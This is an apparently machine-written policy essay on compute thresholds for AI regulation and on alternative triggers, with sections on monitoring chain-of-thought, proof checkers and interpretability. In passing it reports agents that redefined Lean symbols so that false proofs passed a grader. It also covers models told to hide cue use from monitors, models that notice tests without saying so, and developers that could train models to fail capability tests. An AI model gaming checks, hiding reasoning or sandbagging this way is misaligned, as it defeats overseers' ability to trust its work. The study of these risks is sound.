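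Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested whether more loops make the written reasoning less revealing. They gave the models a cue, such as the right answer, and in some tests told them to hide that they had used it. The score was

monitorability = share of correct answers where the monitor sees the cue at work / share of correct answers that needed the cue

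with a maximum of 1. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time without the cue and 80% with it. Half of its correct answers then needed the cue. If the monitor detects the cue's influence in 30% of them, the score is 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%.

When Wang and colleagues told the smaller Ouro model to hide the cue, increasing the loops from four to eight lowered its score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions. The score changed little on five of the eight kinds of task. Looped models also weren't consistently harder to monitor than ordinary ones of similar size or depth, so a looped design alone doesn't show that a system is harder to oversee.

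It is also unclear why GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. Some observers suspect the model is looped, but a more capable model may also need to write less down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If capability is the main cause, written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring the largest models even if nobody changes the architecture.

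None of the enacted thresholds depends on whether people can read a model's reasoning. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would have companies report a measure of this called opaque serial depth, which is roughly the longest chain of computation a model can perform without producing readable text. Outside experts would verify the reports, which would include unreleased research models. Redwood also wants companies to disclose whether their agents exchange internal vectors. If they do, a team of agents may leave no readable record like the one in Vaid's experiments.

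### What a proof checker guarantees

Neuro-symbolic systems are the best case for thinking that a move away from large language models could make oversight easier. AlphaProof, for example, writes its proofs in Lean, so anyone can recheck them without understanding the neural network that found them.

The same approach works for software. A programmer writes a precise specification of what a program must do, and the checker verifies a proof that the program does it for every input, whereas ordinary tests try only some inputs. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, language models are making this verification feasible at a much larger scale.

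But a checked proof shows only that a statement follows from its definitions and assumptions. Someone still has to choose the right statement to prove. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that its output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

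An experiment with 100 Google DeepMind agents shows how a system can exploit this gap. The agents were proving mathematical statements in Lean, and the grader blocked certain commands they might use to cheat. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent noticed that it could still redefine the symbols in a statement. This left the text of an unproven conjecture unchanged but gave it a new meaning that was trivially true.

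The agents had solved 37 problems honestly. They used the trick to get false proofs accepted for the remaining 34 in 27 minutes, according to tbreak. The system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the false ones while looking for good techniques. About 24% of the agents objected, for example by warning others or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop it.

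Lean verified true statements, but not the ones the researchers cared about. This loophole looks easy to close by keeping the definitions in a file that agents can't edit. The general problem is harder, because a person has to read the statement and every definition behind it and decide whether they mean what they should. That is usually far less work than checking a long proof, so Lean still helps a lot.

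Computer-checked proofs help less with the dangers that most concern lawmakers. A checker can verify an attack on an encryption scheme as easily as a proof that the scheme is secure. Few everyday tasks have a specification that a computer can check. The tiny puzzle solvers produce neither a checkable proof nor written reasoning, but they can do little harm while they only solve puzzles.

### Small models on private hardware

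Companies usually run their most capable models on servers they control, so they can monitor how people and agents use the models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which detectors read a model's internal activity and suspicious cases go first to AI reviewers and investigators, then to people who can respond.

Once somebody downloads a model and runs it on their own computer, the developer can't do any of this. The developer also can't withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous, or stop a user from training it to answer harmful requests.

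Training compute is a poor guide to which models people can run privately, because running a model depends mostly on having enough memory. A common way to shrink a model is to store each parameter in half a byte. At that size, an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 4 gigabytes and fits on a laptop. Qwen-2.5 72B needs about 36 gigabytes, which a powerful desktop can provide. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 336 gigabytes, far more than most personal computers have, although its pretraining took less than half as much compute as Qwen's. These figures exclude the extra memory a model uses while running.

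When a model is widely available, its use is harder to monitor, but outsiders can study it more easily. Vaid could examine the internals of one of the small open models but not those of OpenAI's, and Ferreira and Wang both relied on open models. An outside researcher may therefore understand a small public model better than a large private one whose developer has far more legal duties.

Heim and Koessler give the usual reply to worries about small models, which is that less capable systems pose less risk. *Monitoring Monitorability* adds some support, finding that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model's reasoning is also easier to monitor, although the model costs more to run. A company that stayed under a threshold by using small models with long written reasoning might therefore end up with a system that is easier to oversee.

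That benefit depends on someone reading the reasoning, and a criminal running a model at home has no reason to let anyone read it. The reply is also weaker for hacking than for most other dangers, because AISI found that a less capable model with twenty times as many tokens could outperform the best models. The reply is stronger for tasks that need abilities only the largest models have, at least until smaller models acquire them.

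### How far interpretability tools reach

If overseers can't rely on what a model writes, they can try to read its internal activity. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully understand how neural networks work. In the December 3, 2026 update, Lindsey says the team now focuses more on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is the concern that models will do more of their thinking without writing it down. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

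The simplest tools are probes, small classifiers that learn to recognise a pattern in a network's internal numbers. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models cheat on tasks, and probes that detect it. Probes don't require a transformer, but building one requires access to the model's internals and examples of the behaviour, and each model needs a newly trained probe.

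A newer method explains a model's internal activity in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) starts with two copies of the model being studied. One learns to describe a piece of the activity in text, and the other learns to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the text must have captured much of the information. Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it in its output.

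This method depends more on the network's ability to write language than on the transformer architecture. It might carry over to a state space model, which also passes vectors between layers and writes text. It can't be used in the same form on a puzzle solver or a specialised prover, because it needs a copy of the network to write descriptions, and those networks can't write ordinary sentences.

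Other tools explain individual neurons, the small units that make up a network. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Some of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, an older image network that isn't a transformer. Researchers had found almost no easily interpretable neurons in its last layer. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. So a change of architecture can make a network easier to understand, even if its designers only wanted better performance.

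The leading companies keep their newest designs secret, so it is harder to say whether the same tools work on them. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a LessWrong post, testingthewaters (2026) expects at least some of the neuron research to carry over, perhaps until fully recurrent networks replace transformers. A developer that switched to such a network might have to rebuild some of its monitoring tools, but the frontier rules wouldn't require this if the model fell below the thresholds.

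## Would a different trigger create a different way out

Compute thresholds can miss capable systems, including some that are hard to oversee, so lawmakers, developers and researchers have proposed other triggers. One proposal would keep compute as the trigger but lower the threshold. Others would base the trigger on how well a model predicts text, how much a company spends, or what a finished model can do. Each would catch some systems that current laws miss but would also give developers a reason to keep a different number low.

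### A lower compute line

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. The draft sets the threshold for frontier models at 10^25 operations, as in Europe, instead of the 10^26 in the American state laws. The lower threshold would cover Llama 3.1 405B and probably many of the Claude models that Anthropic trained below 10^26 in 2026, but not DeepSeek-V3, which used fewer than 10^25 operations. It would also keep capabilities that take 10^26 operations today under the law for another 15 to 25 months, if the compute needed to reach them falls three- to sixfold a year.

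David Sacks objected the next day that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, but said some of its ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St. On November 30 he added that the bill's threshold of 10^25 operations is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 used to train the leading models (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

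A threshold of 10^27 may fit the very largest models, but it is a poor guide to the frontier as a whole. It would miss most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier.

Sacks's argument about costs is stronger. If 10^26 operations cost $70 million to $200 million, a run of 10^25 costs $7 million to $20 million. A well-funded start-up can afford that, and a fixed compliance bill is a larger share of the cost of a smaller run. Suppose compliance costs $1.1 million, the top of the range for the American rules, and each doubling of compute adds the same revenue. With a threshold of 10^26, cutting a run to stay below it is worthwhile only for runs planned at up to 11% to 18% above the threshold. With a threshold of 10^25, it is worthwhile for runs up to 35% to 61% above. A lower threshold would therefore give more developers a reason to stay below it, and most of them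 would be small.

The usual reply is that a law can limit the expensive duties to large developers, as California's does with its $500 million revenue threshold. The federal FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, takes the same approach. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a threshold of more than 10^26 operations that the Commerce Department could adjust by rule. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, and only the very largest would have to hire licensed outside auditors. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, defended the bill by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

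This answers most of Sacks's complaint. It also weakens the incentive to stay below the threshold, because a start-up would have few duties above it. But it reopens part of the gap that the lower threshold was supposed to close, since a small company that trains a dangerous model efficiently would be covered by the law and still have few duties to the public.

A lower threshold also doesn't necessarily make a law stricter. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which has a higher threshold. Hashim thought the draft might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

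Developers' efforts to avoid a threshold depend more on the duties it triggers than on exactly where it is set, and the bills now before Congress would make those duties much heavier. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three in *The strongest AI bills yet*: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act is the strictest on releases, requiring developers to get approval before each one.

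Waiting for approval could burden a developer far more than paperwork does. If approval took four months, a company would do better to shrink even a run of almost three times the threshold to below it. Estimates of avoidance under today's disclosure laws suggest that only runs slightly over the threshold are worth shrinking, so they may be much too low for a licensing law.

### A limit on pretraining loss

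Some researchers would rather measure the result of pretraining than the computation that goes into it. Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed this on November 22. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and the measure is pretraining loss:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here n is the number of tokens in a test text, and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 0.9 corresponds to a typical probability of about 41%, and a loss of 0.7 to about 50%. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a limit on one is a limit on the other.)

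Pachocki argues that most of the intelligence in AI models comes from learning to predict text, and that surprising new abilities mainly follow from getting better at it. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's own measure, compared with about 0.876 for GPT-4.5. The rates Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated imply that going from GPT-4.5's loss to 0.7 would have taken eight years at the pace of 2022 to 2025, but takes about 14 months at the pace since February 2026.

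Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The limits would be voluntary and would not trigger legal duties, but they raise the same question of how developers respond to a limit on one number.

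Loss has an advantage over compute as a trigger. A developer that finds a better pretraining method can reach the same capability with fewer operations and drop below a compute threshold. The better method doesn't help it avoid a loss trigger, because loss depends on how well the model predicts, regardless of how much computation the developer used. Someone at the evaluation group METR, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, prefers loss to compute for this reason.

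Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. Kaplan welcomed the data and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three problems with using it as a limit. One is that loss doesn't register what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures for OpenAI's models, with capability measured on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index:

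| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss tends to indicate its minimum capabilities but not its maximum.

The limit would also be easy to game, because a developer could make the loss look worse while barely affecting the model's abilities. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the model's loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but other changes are harder to judge because a company might have good technical reasons for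 them, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in missing words.

Even an honest comparison takes care, because companies cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,200. If one company cuts the passage into 1,500 tokens and the other into 2,000, the models' losses per token are 0.8 and 0.6. Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to a common limit than they are. Regulators could fix this by measuring loss per character on a shared text, but they couldn't apply that measure to systems that don't predict text, such as the tiny puzzle solvers.

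Kaplan's remaining objection is that if a limit covers only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of producing models that act against their developers' intentions. Reinforcement learning trains a model to do whatever earns the reward, so the model can learn to exploit mistakes in the scoring. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

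This is the clearest current argument that limiting one input redirects development. It rests on a substitute that developers already use and know works, and the scores for GPT-4o and o3 show how much capability that substitute can add. Arguments about compute thresholds are usually weaker on this point, because nobody has shown that a group of small models or a new architecture can replace a large training run across a wide range of tasks. Kaplan also helps run Anthropic, which would be subject to the limit. Anthropic therefore has an interest in the outcome, but Kaplan also knows what its researchers would do next.

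It is still a forecast, and only part of it applies to the laws. A cap should redirect much more effort than a compute threshold, because a cap forbids a developer from going further, while crossing a threshold mostly means spending some money and disclosing information. The substitute also differs, since moving work from pretraining to reinforcement learning doesn't get a developer under the California or EU thresholds, which count the compute used for both.

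Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress a loss limit would leave untouched. Ivanov took 19 openly available reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, measured the loss of the pretrained model behind each one, and fitted a formula that predicts capability from that loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, capability rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of the progress would have continued without any fall in loss. (The 95% interval is 35% to 75%.)

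If that holds for the leading companies, a loss limit could at most halve the speed of progress, unless later training needs ever better pretrained models to work on. The effect could be smaller, because these developers were free to improve pretraining too, and a limit would have left them more researchers and chips for everything else. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to companies that keep their models private.

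Larsen and colleagues also warn that developers would keep discovering better pretraining methods while the limit was in force, and would save them up. Once the limit rose, or one company broke it, progress could quickly return to roughly where it would have been without the limit. Somebody could also leak or steal the unused methods in the meantime. Lorica mentions the same risk.

Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal. They think that obvious gaming would be discovered, that a delay is valuable even if some of the progress returns later, and that gains outside pretraining make a loss limit incomplete but not harmful. They would prefer to combine it with restrictions on new pretraining methods.

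Pachocki had listed progress outside pretraining among the proposal's known weaknesses and had also asked for limits based on "other measurements", so Kaplan's reply is strongest against a limit on loss alone. Kaplan would add to that limit a test of overall capability after all training, a test of whether the model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to Faisal, Kaplan also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies, since nobody else can check figures for unreleased models.

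### Rules for companies

In their 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the law should place its main duties on companies instead of models, and could identify those companies by their spending on AI research and development. They reason that much of the risk comes from how a developer works as a whole, including how well it protects its models from theft and how it uses them internally before release, and that rules applied one model at a time are poorly suited to those activities.

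For architecture, this is a large improvement. A company would keep the same duties if it replaced one large model with ten small ones, built a specialised prover, or used a new kind of network. Regulators could also ask about research, most of which compute thresholds leave out. If the threshold were $1 billion a year, for example, Anthropic would have far exceeded it. Josh You estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026.

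The main weakness of a spending threshold is that it can miss new entrants. A start-up could pay for a training run of 10^26 operations and still spend far less than $1 billion. It could reach similar capabilities for even less by distilling another company's model or by adding reinforcement learning to one it had downloaded. A spending threshold also covers companies that have little to do with frontier AI, such as a bank that spends heavily on fraud-detection software.

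A spending threshold would give companies a reason to split up. One that spends $1.8 billion might become two that spend $900 million each. Lawmakers can prevent the simplest version by counting affiliates together, as SB 53 does for revenue and American regulators do for banking groups. It is harder to cover independent firms linked only by contracts. One could pretrain a model, another could train it further and a third could write the scaffold, and perhaps none would spend enough to come under the law. However, dividing the work this way means giving up control of valuable technology, so few leading companies would do it just to save on compliance.

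If the trigger were research spending, changing the accounts would be easier than changing the architecture. The same engineer can work on both research and products, and the company has some freedom in how it records that salary. Revenue is harder to disguise, but a revenue threshold would miss a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars and sells nothing yet.

### Capability tests

A rule could also apply to any system that tests positive for a dangerous ability, whatever its design, cost or developer. Of the possible triggers, this is the closest to what lawmakers are worried about. It would cover a small distilled model, a narrow tool for designing toxins, or a group of agents that is dangerous only when they work together, provided somebody tested the whole group.

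The first problem with a capability trigger is timing. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that input-based rules appeal to regulators because regulators can use inputs to predict a model's abilities before anyone trains it. Reasoning models weaken that advantage, since some of their ability comes from training after pretraining and from the compute they use to answer. But a capability test gives no warning before training. By the time a model fails one, employees may already be using it, and a thief can copy its weights.

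The result also depends on how hard the testers try. Suppose a law covered any model that could complete eight-hour hacking tasks 80% of the time. In AISI's tests, frontier models had a time horizon of about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million, so the same model would be exempt under the smaller budget but covered under the larger one. Lawmakers would have to specify the budget, the scaffold and the number of attempts, and a better scaffold published a month later could make the result outdated.

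Thorough testing is affordable for a large developer. At the prices in Yang and colleagues' study, a run of 50 million tokens with Claude Opus 5.5 costs $200 to $1,000, so one such run on each of AISI's 71 short hacking exercises would cost about $14,000 to $71,000. That covers only one type of danger and excludes the cost of specialists' time. Requiring thorough testing for thousands of ordinary models would impose the burden that defenders of compute thresholds warn about.

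A developer that wants to stay outside the rule has a reason to get a low score. Removing instructions for making pathogens from the training text lowers the score and makes the public safer, because the model knows less. But a company could also train the model to fail the test while keeping the knowledge, which leaves the danger in place. Testers can look for hidden ability by briefly training the model to show what it can do, a step that Larsen and colleagues also suggest for auditors of a loss limit. This training requires access to the model's weights, which companies seldom give to outsiders.

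Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising tests as their loss falls, which would make low scores less trustworthy even when the developer is honest. Pachocki also warns that models may gain abilities that nobody tests for today. A capability trigger can't catch those abilities until somebody writes a test for them.

### Combining triggers

Each measure misses different things, so a law can combine several. The most developed version of this approach uses compute as a first filter, lets officials designate models below the threshold, and revises the threshold regularly. The EU has all three powers on paper. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would combine a compute threshold with duties that depend on the developer's size and let the Commerce Department revise the thresholds without a vote in Congress.

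Such a law could close most of the known routes, but each addition makes it harder for a developer to tell in advance whether the law applies:

| Way around a compute threshold | What could close it | Cost in legal certainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trimming a run to finish just below the line | Designating models near the line | Small, since the developer knows it is close |
| Distillation or better training methods | Designation after capability tests, and regular revision | Large, since the result comes after training |
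| A group of small models | Adding up the compute of models that one company sells as a single system | Moderate, since the law must define a system |
| Scaffolds and long reasoning | Testing the finished product with a large token budget | Large, since the result depends on the budget and the scaffold |
| A narrow but dangerous model | A separate line for risky fields, such as biology | Moderate, since the law must define the field |
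| Splitting the company | Counting affiliates together | Small, since company law already has tests for control |

The loss of certainty is a drawback. Under California's current law, a company that plans a training run of 8 × 10^25 operations knows that the model won't trigger the frontier duties. If officials could designate the model, the company would learn whether the duties applied only after spending tens of millions of dollars. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by publishing the criteria, starting the duties only after notice, and letting developers ask for a decision in advance. But an advance decision could cover only the planned compute and design, because the model couldn't be tested before it was trained.

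Uncertainty also makes avoidance less attractive. If p is the chance that officials designate the model anyway, avoidance pays only if

(1 − p) × S > L + R

where S is the compliance cost saved, L is the profit lost and R is the cost of redesign. The effect on trimming is surprisingly small. With S at $1.1 million and a price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, the largest run worth trimming is 1.18 × 10^26 when there is no risk of designation. A 50% risk lowers that only to 1.13 × 10^26, because a company so close to the line gives up very little by trimming. Designation does more to discourage a redesign, since the company has to pay R up front and may end up with the duties anyway. Its main use, though, is probably against drift. A company that wasn't trying to avoid the law can still have built something dangerous below the line.

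Regular revisions would have to be fast to keep up with improving methods. American officials took about a year to rewrite the chip rule that Nvidia had designed around. If methods improve sixfold in a year, a compute threshold that was right in January will be six times too high by the following January. Lawmakers could make the threshold adjust automatically, for example by setting it at a tenth of the largest known training run. Kumar and Manning expect that rule would catch a steady number of models each year. But the threshold would rise as the largest runs grew, even if ever smaller runs were enough to produce a dangerous model. The rule also depends on knowing the size of the largest run, which the companies that train the largest models usually keep secret.

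Designation also requires information, because officials can't designate a model they don't know about. A law could provide it by requiring a short notification at 10^25 operations and keeping the expensive duties for large developers or for models that do badly in tests. A start-up would then have to file a form, which costs far less than the audits and frameworks critics have in mind, so it would have little reason to redesign a model to avoid filing. Models like DeepSeek-V3 would still be below the notification threshold.
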